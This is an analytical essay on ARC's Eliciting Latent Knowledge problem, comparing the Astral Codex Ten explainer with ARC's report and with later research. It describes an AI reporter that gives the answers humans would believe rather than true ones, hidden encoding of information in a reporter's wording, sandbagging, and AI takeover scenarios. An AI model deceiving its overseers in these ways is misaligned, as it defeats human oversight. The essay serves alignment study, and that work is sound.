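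The Astral Codex Ten explainer doesn't cover this version. Alexander's simulator models an ordinary observer, and his standard trick is a photo taped over the lens, which a well-advised owner would think to check for. He does include a strategy in which a smart human operator labels her own attempts to fool the observers, and he mentions ARC's worry that a superintelligent AI could think of tricks she wouldn't. But he doesn't consider giving her an AI assistant, so a reader who thinks of it won't learn from the post that ARC has an answer. That answer assumes a gap between gradient descent and human science. Christiano and colleagues call the gap only plausible, and they accept that a good argument against it would defeat the counterexample.

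### Is the simulator a flatterer?

In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander sums up the danger as a reporter that "tries to tell me what I expected to hear, instead of what's true". Elsewhere he writes of an AI that says what it thinks humans "want to hear". The second phrase describes flattery. The first could mean either what the owner expected before seeing any footage or what the owner would conclude after watching it, and only the latter describes a human simulator.

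The worked example shows why the difference between a simulator and a flatterer matters. Suppose that in 200 of the 990 correctly labelled runs, a thief walks out with the diamond in full view of the camera. The labellers mark it as stolen, and so does the simulator, because anyone would infer that from the footage. A flatterer would report to the owners that the diamond was safe and get all 200 answers wrong, so training would quickly eliminate it. The simulator survives training because it reports bad news whenever the evidence supports it.

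Alexander's formal definition correctly refers to what a human would "think", and the AI in his mirror dialogue calculates what a human is "most likely to believe". Some of the confusion between belief and flattery comes from his jokes. When the questioner asks for a superintelligent insight, the AI replies that the questioner's outgroup, the people on the other side, causes all problems. The questioner already believes this and enjoys hearing it, so the example doesn't distinguish the two.

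ARC's own language isn't much stricter. Christiano and colleagues, discussing one of their later strategies, describe the simulator as trying to give the answers that a human will find most convincing. A reader who summarised the report in ARC's contest thread repeatedly wrote of "lies" that humans would believe, and the first reply was "Looks good to me". Both descriptions suggest a reporter with a motive, but the simulator only has to calculate what a person would infer.

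Another comment on the Alignment Research Center's contest explains this better by describing two worlds in which people ask, "Is there a diamond in the room?" In one world the question is meant literally, and in the other it means "Do I believe there is a diamond in the room?" If nobody in either world can construct a case where the answers differ, both worlds will produce the same training data. On this reading, the simulator correctly answers the question about belief when it was supposed to answer the one about the diamond.

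The phrase about hearing what one expected is therefore misleading. It does not weaken Alexander's argument about training, which depends on what people believe, but it suggests the wrong remedy. Owners worried about flattery might hire labellers who have no stake in the diamond and welcome bad news. Those labellers would see the same doctored footage and also conclude that the diamond was safe, so a simulator trained on their answers would still report that it was.

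## The builder and breaker method, shown through strategies and counterexamples

The idea of hiring disinterested labellers fails once someone describes a case it can't handle, and ARC tested its own ideas the same way. Christiano and colleagues describe this as a game between a builder, who proposes ways to train an honest reporter, and a breaker, who tries to show how each proposal could go wrong.

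### The rules

A round of the game has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case. This is a description of one way the world could be, including how the predictor works internally and how the human labellers reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
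5. The builder can argue that the test case is implausible because its details contradict each other, or that training would produce the good reporter after all.

The builder's first strategy was to train the reporter on easy questions. The breaker defeated it with the human simulator, which does as well in training as the direct translator. The next round starts with a new strategy when the builder has no good reply, as happened here. If the builder's objection succeeds, the breaker has to find a new test case.

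A test case has to be coherent but needn't be likely, so the builder can't rescue a strategy by arguing that real AI systems probably won't reason with Bayes nets. But the builder can keep asking for details in the hope that the breaker's answers will conflict. For example, if the breaker claims that gradient descent has learned facts that human science couldn't discover with the same resources, the builder might ask whether people could learn these facts from particular experiments. The breaker may answer "no" every time unless the builder can find a contradiction.

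The rules also limit what the breaker can count as a failure. The reporter must give a clearly wrong answer even though the model knows better, which Christiano and colleagues break down into three requirements:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the words in it.
- The answer is wrong beyond argument. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off makes a good test case, but one who replaces it atom by atom over many years doesn't.
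- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The usual sign is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while the reporter denies that the event happened.

ARC also set aside arbitrary failures, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". ARC expected ordinary training techniques to prevent these.

The builder's strategies also have to be competitive, meaning they must add little to the cost of training and produce a model that runs about as fast as the original and predicts about as well. Having scientists study the predictor for decades would break this rule, even if the resulting reporter were honest.

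Neither side has to write out every detail. A builder can start with a broad idea, and if the breaker defeats every version of it, the details don't matter. ARC compares this to a mathematician's informal proof, which is acceptable as long as somebody could make it rigorous. ARC hoped to end up with a strategy that works on paper and is ready for experiments. The alternative was a test case that defeats every strategy it can think of and makes it doubt that ELK is possible.

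According to ARC's contest announcement, a proposal could win a prize without being a full solution if the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it. According to ARC's prize results, many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task, such as working out the predictor's internal state. ARC replied that the reporter could pass hidden information to the second AI through its choice of words, whether or not its answers were true. ARC thought this would nearly always be possible, so proposals without a defence against it received only honourable mentions.

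Other entrants restricted the wording and checked the answers for consistency. A reporter could still hide information in its answers about things the footage doesn't settle, such as events on the far side of the moon, but ARC wasn't sure this would always be possible. ARC awarded these proposals prizes because the breaker now had to make an extra pessimistic assumption about the world.

### Why ARC worked this way

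ARC feared that a strategy that works for AI of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards. For example, a method that depends on people outwitting the AI would fail once AI overtook them in important fields. Researchers might get little warning and little time to find a replacement.

ARC also thought that the worst case might be easier to work on than real systems. Researchers can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to build and test one, and they can study failures that current models are too weak to show. In *My research methodology*, Christiano adds that an algorithm meant to work in every case must also work in simple or extreme toy cases, so he can spend much of his time on those. Many machine-learning researchers had told ARC that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback, and ARC partly agreed. It used the search for counterexamples in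 place of experiment or proof.

A counterexample shows that a strategy can fail, but not how often it would, so the method rejects some ideas that might work well on real systems. ARC didn't want people to discard those ideas. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues consider what they would do if someone handed them a powerful AI with very little preparation. They would train many reporters with different combinations of the penalties they had rejected earlier, and treat an action as a problem if any reporter mentioned tampering.

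ARC's later research has taken a different form. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

### How the explainer presents the method

The Astral Codex Ten explainer uses the term "builder-breaker" once, in a passage Alexander quotes from the report. He never states the rules of the game, but he shows it in use by explaining why each of his three sample strategies seems promising and then giving ARC's reason for rejecting it.

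Alexander warns that many of the objections will seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre", and explains that ARC is preparing for superintelligences, with which the slightest failure could mean doom. He says ARC wants to maximise the number of pessimistic assumptions needed before a strategy can fail. ARC's stated goal is stricter, as it wants a strategy for which nobody can find a counterexample. But Alexander's phrase describes well how ARC judged the contest, where one extra assumption could decide whether a proposal won a prize.

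Alexander doesn't mention that a counterexample only has to be coherent. Without that rule, a reader may take each counterexample as a prediction and think the builder can answer it by saying that real AI systems are unlikely to behave that way. ARC would accept that answer as a reason to try the strategy in practice, but the builder wouldn't win the round with it.

### Labels from the person who played the trick

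Alexander's first strategy, on page 25 of the report, is meant to improve the training data. A trusted person operates the vault by hand and tries to fool observers. The operator, rather than the observers, then answers the training questions. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, she could correct the 10 wrong labels if she had staged those runs herself, and training would then favour the direct translator.

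Christiano and colleagues explain the operator's advantage by imagining 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds her plan around 9. An observer of similar intelligence happens to think of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has exploited them, and concludes that there was no tampering.

The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter detects that the plan exploits number 9, so it also gives the right answer. Perfect reasoning would take an impractical amount of computation, so the breaker lets the reporter do the best it can. It will then miss some of the operator's tricks, but according to ARC, only those the predictor has also missed, so the direct translator will get them wrong too. The training data again doesn't favor the translator. The two reporters'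 answers differ only later, when the vault's AI uses a trick that no human would have thought of.

Alexander gets the outline right, including the conclusion that the simulator will always match the translator as far as the operator can tell. But he calls her "smarter" than the people she fools, when her advantage is that she knows what she did. A reader might therefore try to repair the strategy by hiring a genius, but the breaker would have the reporter simulate the genius's reasoning as well as it could. He also first describes her labels as training the security AI to avoid bad plans, before turning to the reporter. In ARC's version, her labels are answers to questions and train the reporter.

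He makes a more serious mistake when he suggests that her plan might "trick every possible human observer". If it did, no simulated observer could see through it, and training would reject the human simulator. ARC's counterexample assumes instead that a sufficiently thorough person could have worked out the trick from the footage and the actions.

The report continues the argument for two more rounds. The builder gives the operator AI assistants, and the breaker answers that gradient descent may learn more efficiently than any process people can follow. The builder then proposes imitative generalisation, which searches for the changes to the human's Bayes net that would let people make the best predictions, and has people adopt them.

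The breaker replies that the best net may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted that net could predict the footage but wouldn't know how to use the net to tell whether the diamond was gone. The authors compare this to aliens giving people code that simulates their own universe. The code would reproduce everything on the video, but people would still have to work out which part of it was the diamond.

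These failures led ARC to consider penalties on the reporter instead of relying on better labels alone. Alexander goes straight from the operator to his first penalty, so his three strategies look like separate attempts rather than responses to earlier counterexamples.

### A penalty on complexity

With a penalty, training looks for the reporter with the lowest total:

total = errors on the training questions + λ × penalty

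The positive number λ sets how much the penalty counts. When the translator and the simulator answer the questions equally well, training favours whichever has the smaller penalty.

The second strategy Alexander describes, on page 38 of the report, penalises the reporter's complexity, which is roughly the length of its shortest description. A translator sounds much shorter to describe than a simulator, because it only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept, while a simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world. ARC doesn't settle on one measure of complexity because it thinks the same counterexample defeats nearly all of them. The invented figures below are in bits, where one bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice.

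| Predictor | Human simulator | Direct translator | Penalty favours |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A simple one, with concepts close to human ones | 1,000 bits | 300 bits | Translator |
| One that thinks in atoms | 1,000 bits | 5,000 bits | Simulator |

The simulator's complexity stays at 1,000 bits because it depends only on the human's net. The translator's complexity can keep growing as the breaker adds layers between the human's concepts and the predictor's. For these layers, Christiano and colleagues suggest rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and then fields. Training a separate reporter for each kind of question would make the translator shorter, but it would still grow with each added layer.

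An example from the Game of Life makes the argument more exact. The translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator has to store how the objects behave, and ARC assumes that this description grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the translator is therefore more complex than the simulator.

Alexander explains the intuition well and correctly concludes that the penalty backfires when translation is more complex than simulation. He also quotes ARC's admission that the physics example isn't particularly realistic.

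Alexander's illustration is less accurate. He imagines a translator that has to consult the entries for "diamond atom #1, diamond atom #2, and so on". That could take a long time, but the instruction to check every atom is short, however many atoms there are. A translator becomes complex when it needs a complicated rule for deciding which arrangements of atoms count as the thing in question. ARC's example was counting the people in a room, and a rule for recognising people from atoms could be very long. Alexander's version would be a better argument against a penalty on computation time, which he doesn't discuss.

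He introduces the strategy with an AI that learns not to kill humans, except those with purple hair or on one particular day in 2025. A preference for simplicity should rule out such exceptions, as ARC assumes when it sets aside the "banana" reporter. But the human simulator follows a rule with no arbitrary exceptions, which is to give the answer a person would give, and that rule may be simpler than translation.

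### A penalty on working with many predictors

The third strategy, on page 45 of the report, uses the fact that a translator depends on the details of one predictor. To check whether a diamond is in the room, the translator might test whether node 38 and node 187 have the same value. In a predictor with a different arrangement of nodes, that test would give meaningless answers. A human simulator needs only the nodes that hold the videos, so it works with any predictor that represents the videos the same way.

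Christiano and colleagues propose adding a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors that the reporter works well with. "Works well" means roughly that its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predictions. Combined with the complexity penalty, and leaving out λ, this gives:

penalty = complexity of the reporter in bits + log₂(number of predictors it works with)

The logarithm measures how many bits it takes to pick out one predictor, which is 500 bits when there are 2⁵⁰⁰ to choose from. A description of a reporter that works with only one predictor already identifies that predictor, but if the reporter works with 2⁵⁰⁰, the designers need another 500 bits to say which one they mean. The penalty therefore favors reporters whose descriptions also help to describe the predictor.

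| Reporter | Complexity | Predictors it works with | Added penalty | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 2⁵⁰⁰ | 500 | 1,500 |
| Direct translator | 1,300 | 1 | 0 | 1,300 |
| Human simulator with a check | 1,020 | 1 | 0 | 1,020 |

In this invented example, the plain simulator would beat the translator by 300 bits on complexity alone, but the extra term puts the translator ahead by 200. The breaker then adds a check to the simulator. If the predictor matches a stored description, the reporter simulates a human as before, and otherwise it outputs nonsense. The check adds 20 bits and makes the simulator work with only one predictor.

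The figure of 20 bits assumes that the right predictor is unusually easy to describe. If the stored description took 500 bits, the total would be 1,500 and the translator would win. With these numbers, the check succeeds only if the description takes fewer than 300 bits. ARC argues that a predictor can have an enormous net and still be simple to describe, as when a few physical laws govern a great many atoms. But it notes that a good predictor must also know what rooms with people in them are like, which involves a lot of human psychology. ARC doubts that this added complexity saves the strategy but says the question "isn't completely settled".

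Nobody can count all the possible predictors, so ARC's algorithm estimates how hard it is to find another one that fits. It starts from the real predictor and searches for a simpler one that still makes the reporter's answers look plausible. The more the search can simplify the predictor, the larger the penalty. A human simulator should get a large penalty because its answers would still look plausible with a much simpler predictor.

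Alexander compares the strategy to testing a Chinese translator with a recording in Japanese, Arabic or Klingon. An honest translator will be confused, while a fake will "translate" it as smoothly as ever. The analogy conveys the idea well and would also have illustrated the counterexample, since a fake who learned to recognise the sound of Chinese and act confused by any other language would pass the test. Alexander also credits "Paul" with the example of switching the predictor from atomic physics to quantum field theory, but the report's discussion of this strategy doesn't include it.

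He correctly describes the counterexample as an AI that memorises the innards it should be attached to and produces gibberish for any others. He then writes that this AI would do better "under a complexity penalty", because it works only with that exact pattern. That reason applies to the penalty on the number of predictors, not the one on complexity. Memorising makes the reporter more complex, so the complexity part of the penalty rises from 1,000 to 1,020. The reporter does better overall because the other part falls from 500 to 0. Because he names the wrong penalty, readers don't learn that memorising increases the complexity penalty, or that the counterexample works only when the predictor is simple to describe.

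Two contest entrants tried to strengthen the strategy by also penalising any reporter that is easy to convert into one that works with many predictors. That would catch the simulator with a check, since the check is easy to remove. In the Alignment Research Center's prize results, the breaker answers with a scrambled version of the same reporter. Converting the scrambled version is as hard as training a new human simulator, and it may still be simpler than a direct translator.

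### Compressing the predictor's state

Alexander describes one contest idea, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) credits in its prize results to Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and to an entrant called "P". In ARC's summary, one AI compresses the predictor's internal state into a shorter code that contains enough information to answer a chosen set of questions. Another AI, the reconstructor, tries to recover the camera footage from the code, and training penalises the compressor if the reconstructor succeeds. The reporter sees only the code. A human simulator works from the footage, so if the code doesn't reveal the footage, answering honestly may be the reporter's easiest remaining option.

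In ARC's counterexample, the compressor does the human simulation. Suppose the only questions are whether the diamond is in the room and whether the door is shut. The compressor predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and stores the two answers, "yes" and "yes". The reconstructor can't rebuild a video from two bits, so the compressed code passes the test. The reporter then reads out the stored answers. If the diamond is gone and the footage shows a photo of it, the first answer is false.

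In Alexander's version, the designers train an AI that they know to be a human simulator and check whether it can answer questions from the compressed state. Once it can't, they give the compressed state to the reporter. If the reporter can answer the same questions, he writes, "then you know it's honest". The test in ARC's summary uses no known human simulator and checks whether the compressed state reveals the footage. Alexander may have been following one of the entries, since ARC's summary covers a family of similar proposals. In either version, passing the test doesn't prove that the reporter is honest, because the compressed state might contain the human's mistaken answers in a form that the reporter can read and the test simulator can't.

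He mentions in brackets that ARC isn't sure about the idea and has "a heroically perverse compression scheme to defeat it". ARC concedes that the scheme may not be feasible, since the crudest version would have to list every possible world. It also agrees that the proposal makes a bad reporter's job harder. It expects that in practice the best compressor would translate in some places and simulate a human in others.

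The scheme is perverse only in how much computation it might take. It produces a more efficient code than honest translation would, because it can discard everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to a human. The designers asked for a short code that answers the questions and hides the footage, and the scheme provides one. The Alignment Research Center's contest announcement describes this as a general strategy for the breaker, who supposes that you "get what you train for".

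### What the explainer leaves out

The most important omission is the penalty on computation time. To answer a question, a human simulator has to do inference in the human's net, while a direct translator can look up results the predictor has already computed, which should be quicker.

The breaker can make the predictor's net very large. Christiano and colleagues mention one with 10¹³ nodes, and if a question depended on just 1% of them, the translator would have to read 100 billion. But the simulator is supposed to reason as well as it can, so it might also need more time to keep up with a better predictor. To be sure of winning, the breaker must assume that the training questions never require very difficult reasoning. Designers could look for harder questions that the translator can still answer. Asking what an encrypted message says wouldn't help, because probably neither reporter could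 answer. Christiano and colleagues write that this counterexample leaves "much more hope" than the earlier ones. Alexander calls his three strategies a representative sample, but they don't include this more promising line of work.

The report's next strategy is to penalise a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. A translator can read the diamond's location as soon as the predictor has worked it out, while a simulator has to wait for the final footage. The breaker responds by imagining a robber who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, the owner is sure to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft is still undecided. A reporter that gives that belief as its answer can finish before an honest one.

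Another strategy compares the reporter's answers across different inputs. A person might notice that, in two nearly identical runs, the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where it is visible. The breaker supposes that a bad reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people apply. The authors consider this argument "very far from watertight".

In its contest announcement, the Alignment Research Center summarized the results of these rounds as nine features of a difficult test case. A proposal had to work when all nine were present, or show that some were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

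| Feature of the test case | Strategy it counters | In the explainer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human and AI concepts differ so much that translation is very complex | Complexity penalty | Yes |
| 2. The human's net is far simpler than the predictor's | Complexity penalty | Yes, loosely |
| 3. The predictor's net is huge, and each human concept depends on a fixed share of it | Time penalty | Only hinted at, in the list of diamond atoms |
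| 4. The human simulator can reason well enough at little cost | Time penalty | No |
| 5. The model can sometimes tell what a human will believe before it knows the truth | Penalty on results computed late | No |
| 6. The predictor's net is huge but has a short description, simpler than the human's net | Penalty on working with many predictors | No |
| 7. The predictor foresees some tampering that looks innocent to humans | Training on human labels | Yes |
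| 8. After tampering, there may be no further action that reveals it | Extra sensors and experiments | In part, as "Security Hell" |
| 9. Hidden tampering may have nothing recognisable in common with visible tampering | Learning from visible tampering | No |

The last two features respond to proposals that ARC received after publishing the report. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* traces those proposals to the hope that people could expose tampering with one sensor by deploying others or running experiments, and the hope that covert tampering will resemble tampering that people can see.

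The nine features also make it harder to combine strategies. In the invented figures, a predictor that represents the world as atoms needs a 5,000-bit translator. If the predictor also has a short description, the simulator with a check still totals about 1,020, so adding the third strategy to the second doesn't help. The explainer shows each strategy failing separately, so a reader could reasonably suppose that using both would work.

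A reader could start playing the game from the explainer alone, because it explains what the builder is looking for and gives several examples of a breaker's reply. But it doesn't cover how ARC answered the idea of limiting the reporter's computation time, or what kind of training question might make that idea work. The contest announcement advises entrants to test a proposed penalty on at least one concrete case with all nine features and confirm that it favours the translator. To do that, a reader would need the report, for which Alexander gives the page numbers.

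## Whether the problem can be solved: the post's claims and research since

ARC found a counterexample to every strategy in its report, yet Christiano and colleagues ended the report hopefully. In the Astral Codex Ten explainer, Alexander quotes them calling a worst-case solution "ARC's Plan A" and describing their progress towards it as efficient. He also quotes Nate Soares, who argues that a reporter would fail when it was most needed, and Mark Xu, who puts the chance of a full solution at about one in three. Since then, ARC has changed its approach, and other researchers have proved a theorem they call an impossibility result.

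### Xu's one in three

In April 2022, after ARC had spent about nine months on the problem, Xu estimated the odds of solving all of it in the worst case as "maybe 1/3rd chance?" He thought ARC had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but hadn't found anything like a core obstruction. He wrote that ARC would keep the problem in its full form until it found a counterexample that seemed to show why a solution was impossible, or possibly until it had gone a long time without tangible progress. Alexander quotes these conditions along with the number. Xu set no deadline, so nobody can yet judge the estimate right or wrong.

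In November 2022, Christiano described ARC's next approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. He kept the vault, the cameras and the predictor, but now wanted a way to separate plans that keep the diamond in place from plans that only make it appear to stay. In ordinary runs, the predictor's output shows a diamond because there is one in front of the camera. If it predicts the same picture after a new plan, but the usual explanation no longer accounts for the prediction, the system should raise an alarm. Filan (2023) interviewed Xu about this work and presented it as a way to detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

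Unlike a direct translator, an anomaly detector of this kind wouldn't answer questions about the diamond, so it wouldn't need a full mapping from the AI's concepts to human ones. It also wouldn't have to learn from examples of visible tampering, which may have nothing in common with hidden tampering. But ARC would need an exact account of what it means to explain a prediction, and much of its later research has been about that.

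One result was the paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which ARC described as addressing an open problem central to its approach to ELK. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone finds a connection, and ARC wanted to make this reasoning precise. ARC also tried its approach on the Game of Life, where it looked for gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally, by searching for the reason behind correlations in a model's output. By October 2024, when ARC surveyed its publications in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, it was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the ELK report.

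### Where ARC stood in 2026

By June 2026 the Alignment Research Center had published *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which one of its researchers describes the work as he sees it. The aim is to estimate how a network will behave by analysing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), rather than by running it on sample inputs and assuming it would behave the same way on others.

He illustrates the difference with prime factors. Give a whole number the value +1 if it has an even number of them and −1 if it has an odd number, and let *S* be the average value of the numbers up to 2³⁰. Someone who samples *m* of these numbers would estimate:

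*S* ≈ (1/*m*) × (sum of the *m* values)

This assumes that the rest resemble the sample. ARC's alternative starts from the presumption that the two values are equally common and that one number's value tells you nothing about another's. The first guess is therefore zero, and checking *m* numbers corrects it only for those numbers:

*S* ≈ (1/2³⁰) × (sum of the *m* values)

Suppose a deceptive model behaves well on every input its testers try and badly on others. The first kind of estimate would miss this because it relies on the tested inputs being typical. The second would predict good behaviour on untested inputs only if something in the model's weights explained it.

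ARC has an algorithm that can beat sampling in this way for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. But the comparison averages over random settings of the weights, and a trained network's weights aren't random. ARC hopes to find the structure that training adds and use it to improve the estimate, but the researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of this. Mechanistic anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner". He can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

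In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he came back as executive director, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Those goals require ARC to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to use them to answer questions that sampling can't. Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation. ARC also needs finding the explanation to be not much harder than finding the behaviour, and he puts the odds of that at less than even.

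Xu was estimating the chance that somebody would solve worst-case ELK, with no time limit, while Christiano's figure is for a particular research programme with a deadline, so the difference between 33% and 10% doesn't show a fall. But the programme is at an early stage. In the comments, Christiano writes that ARC can't yet explain "even the simplest networks" to its own standard.

Another exchange under the post shows how much of the original problem remains. A reader asked how ARC would recognise a chess program that was deliberately not playing well. Christiano replied that the system would never report that the program wasn't trying. But if people asked how likely the program was to win, the estimate would drop, because a correct explanation would include whatever was making it lose. To catch an AI trying to seize power, they could ask how likely an investigation was to find something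 horribly wrong.

He concedes that this fails if the AI takes over in a way that an investigation wouldn't reveal. As with the doctored camera, a system that forecasts what investigators would find has the same blind spot as a human simulator. Christiano proposes to fix this by asking about the causes of people's observations as well as the observations themselves. He admits that ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because it expects finding explanations at all to be the harder part.

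David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for just over a year, came to doubt the programme for other reasons, which he explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Explaining everything a large model does would probably be too much work, so the search for explanations has to focus on whatever could lead to a catastrophe. In his post on finding explanations, Matolcsi calls this step crucial and writes that "it seems extremely hard, and we don't know how to do it". ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

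None of this is the fundamental counterexample Xu had in mind. In June 2026 ARC still referred readers to the ELK report for its broader agenda, and still rejected any algorithm if it could see a plausible way for the algorithm to break down eventually. An outside survey, Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, also lists the worst case as the target of this research, with between one and ten people working on it.

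Forecasters expected slow progress too. In July 2025, Mantic's question *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026* stood at 74%. This is weak evidence, since the person who wrote the question also decides the answer. A "no" could also mean that researchers had moved on to a simpler problem that turned out to be what alignment needed, without anyone having solved ELK.

### Soares's objection

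Soares expects AI abilities to increase suddenly. In the passage Astral Codex Ten quotes, developers are using an ELK head to help train an AI that isn't yet very capable. The AI then takes what he calls a "sharp left turn" and quickly becomes good at many things outside its training. Flaws in its goals that made no difference before are now dangerous, and the developers have to remove them.

His first worry is that the new abilities may not have come from gradient descent. Human technology advanced quickly because knowledge accumulated in culture, not in genes, and an AI might also improve through something other than its training. The developers then couldn't easily train the bad behaviour away, even if the reporter had told them about it.

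He also expects the AI's concepts to change too fast for the reporter to follow. He compares the reporter to brain-imaging tools that researchers keep refining as mammals evolve. By the time primates appear, the tools can read the visual cortex quite well. Then a primate invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools can't make sense of its thoughts about topology.

Soares argues that a reporter would need great ability to keep up with and understand such an alien mind, and that the first AI with that ability would probably have already made the jump. If the reporter makes the jump too, the developers have to keep it honest while its own abilities are changing, which is the problem they wanted it to solve. He concludes that the proposal avoids the hard part by assuming that most abilities come from the slow process of gradient descent.

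Alexander doesn't reply to Soares. He turns next to Xu's earlier comment, which doesn't address sudden jumps, and a reader could easily mistake Xu's one-in-three estimate for an answer. Xu was estimating the chance that a training method exists that would make a reporter honest, while Soares doubts that such a method would still help after a jump, so they could both be right.

ARC's statement of the problem covers much of Soares's second worry, since a solution would have to work however far the AI's concepts moved from people's. The reporter also doesn't have to decipher an alien mind from outside, and it has better results to draw on as the predictor improves. Soares's last point still stands, because designers would have to make sure the reporter kept translating honestly while the predictor's concepts changed. A worst-case solution would ensure this, but ARC doesn't have one.

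The researcher at the Alignment Research Center partly agrees with Soares that starting too late is dangerous. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights could end up scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms. In the primate example, researchers who had followed every stage of the animal's development would have a better chance of understanding its mathematics.

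This wouldn't help if the new abilities came from somewhere other than training. Worst-case ELK requires a method that works however gradient descent shapes the AI's mind, so Soares's first worry falls outside ARC's problem and could remain even if ELK were completely solved.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano disputes that there will be such a jump. He thinks his 2016 forecast of what transformative AI would look like describes AI in 2026 well, and he suspects that the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI will be even smaller than those of the past ten years. In his view, an AI that hacked the company Hugging Face to earn reward and one that tried to take over the US government would be doing much the same thing at different levels of ability.

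This is the most direct reply to Soares, but it is also a prediction, and Christiano is judging his own earlier forecast. A decade of fairly continuous progress gives some reason to doubt that a jump will come later, though it doesn't rule one out. Most of Soares's case against ELK depends on such a jump. Christiano still thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he describes ARC's work as a backup for that case.

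### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make the strongest-sounding argument against Xu's estimate. They model training with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with added nodes for the AI's decisions and the score it receives.

Let *Y* be whether the diamond is in the vault, *D* the AI's answer and *E* the evaluator's best guess. The evaluator could be a person or an automated check. The AI scores 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 otherwise. An honest AI gives the value of *Y* that is most probable under its own model of the world. An "evaluation simulator" gives the value that the evaluator would choose. The human simulator is one example. In the paper, an AI is "robustly capable" on a set of situations if it gives the highest-scoring answer in all of them.

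Their two main theorems cover different kinds of evaluator:

| Evaluator in training | Evaluator in some other situation | What training produces |
|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes the AI can predict | Any | An evaluation simulator, if the AI is robustly capable |
| Makes no mistakes | Makes mistakes | Possibly an evaluation simulator, if training has no preference among robustly capable AIs |

Alexander says an AI will "definitely" learn to convince people if thieves fool the observers in training, and the first theorem gives this some support. An AI that could predict the 10 wrong labels in the earlier example would have to repeat them to get the highest score. But the theorem assumes an AI that gets the best possible score, and real training doesn't guarantee that. ARC's hope that a bias towards honesty might outweigh a few errors depends on the AI getting less than the best possible score.

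The second theorem covers the tie, where the labels are all correct. The proof is short:

1. During training, the true answer and the evaluator's answer are always the same, so an AI that aims at either gets a perfect score.
2. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong.
3. An AI that aims to match the evaluator repeats the mistake there, although it had a perfect score in training.
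4. If the training strategy is indifferent among AIs with perfect scores, it may produce this one.

Christiano and colleagues had already made this argument informally in 2021. Friedl and colleagues add a proof and state clearly what it depends on.

Step 4 depends on indifference. The paper calls a strategy indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. ARC tried to avoid this with its penalties. If a penalty on complexity favors the translator over a simulator with an equally perfect score, the theorem doesn't apply. Such a penalty could still fail, but showing that would take another argument.

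ARC's argument against the complexity penalty relies on an ontology mismatch, which Friedl and colleagues explicitly set aside. They assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. The proof therefore shows that the tie can arise even when people and the AI share all their concepts. It doesn't establish whether some preference among tied reporters could favour the honest one when people and the AI have different concepts.

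According to the abstract, no strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can produce an honest agent with certainty, which is a broader claim than the theorem. Such a strategy could still prefer simpler or faster reporters, and the theorem covers it only if developers can't rule out the simulator. The theorem also gives no probability for a bad outcome, so a method that produced an honest reporter 99 times out of 100 would be consistent with it.

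That method would still fall short of ARC's standard, under which the theorem is a counterexample to every indifferent strategy. ARC can still look for a justified reason to prefer some reporters over others, or use information from inside the network. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to provide feedback.

A more encouraging result in their paper is that an AI's honest answers are exactly the true ones if it has enough information to identify the right answer and is capable enough to use it. They compare this to a football referee whose linesmen never make mistakes. If the referee trusts them, his honest calls will be correct, but if he wrongly suspects them of taking bribes, he may make an honest call that is false. Rewarding such an AI for true answers therefore also rewards honest ones, as long as the evaluator can tell which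 answers are true.

### Telling the reporters apart in real models

An experiment can distinguish the two reporters only if the researchers know the true answer in a case that would fool the person whose labels trained the model. Friedl and colleagues give an example in which an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty. A model could learn either to recognise faulty code or to predict the engineer's verdict, and these would give different answers on bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. If the researchers had planted the bugs themselves, they could see which one the model had learned.

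Some researchers look for the answer in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. The research group EleutherAI gives the same reason for this as ARC: people won't always be able to check what a smarter model claims.

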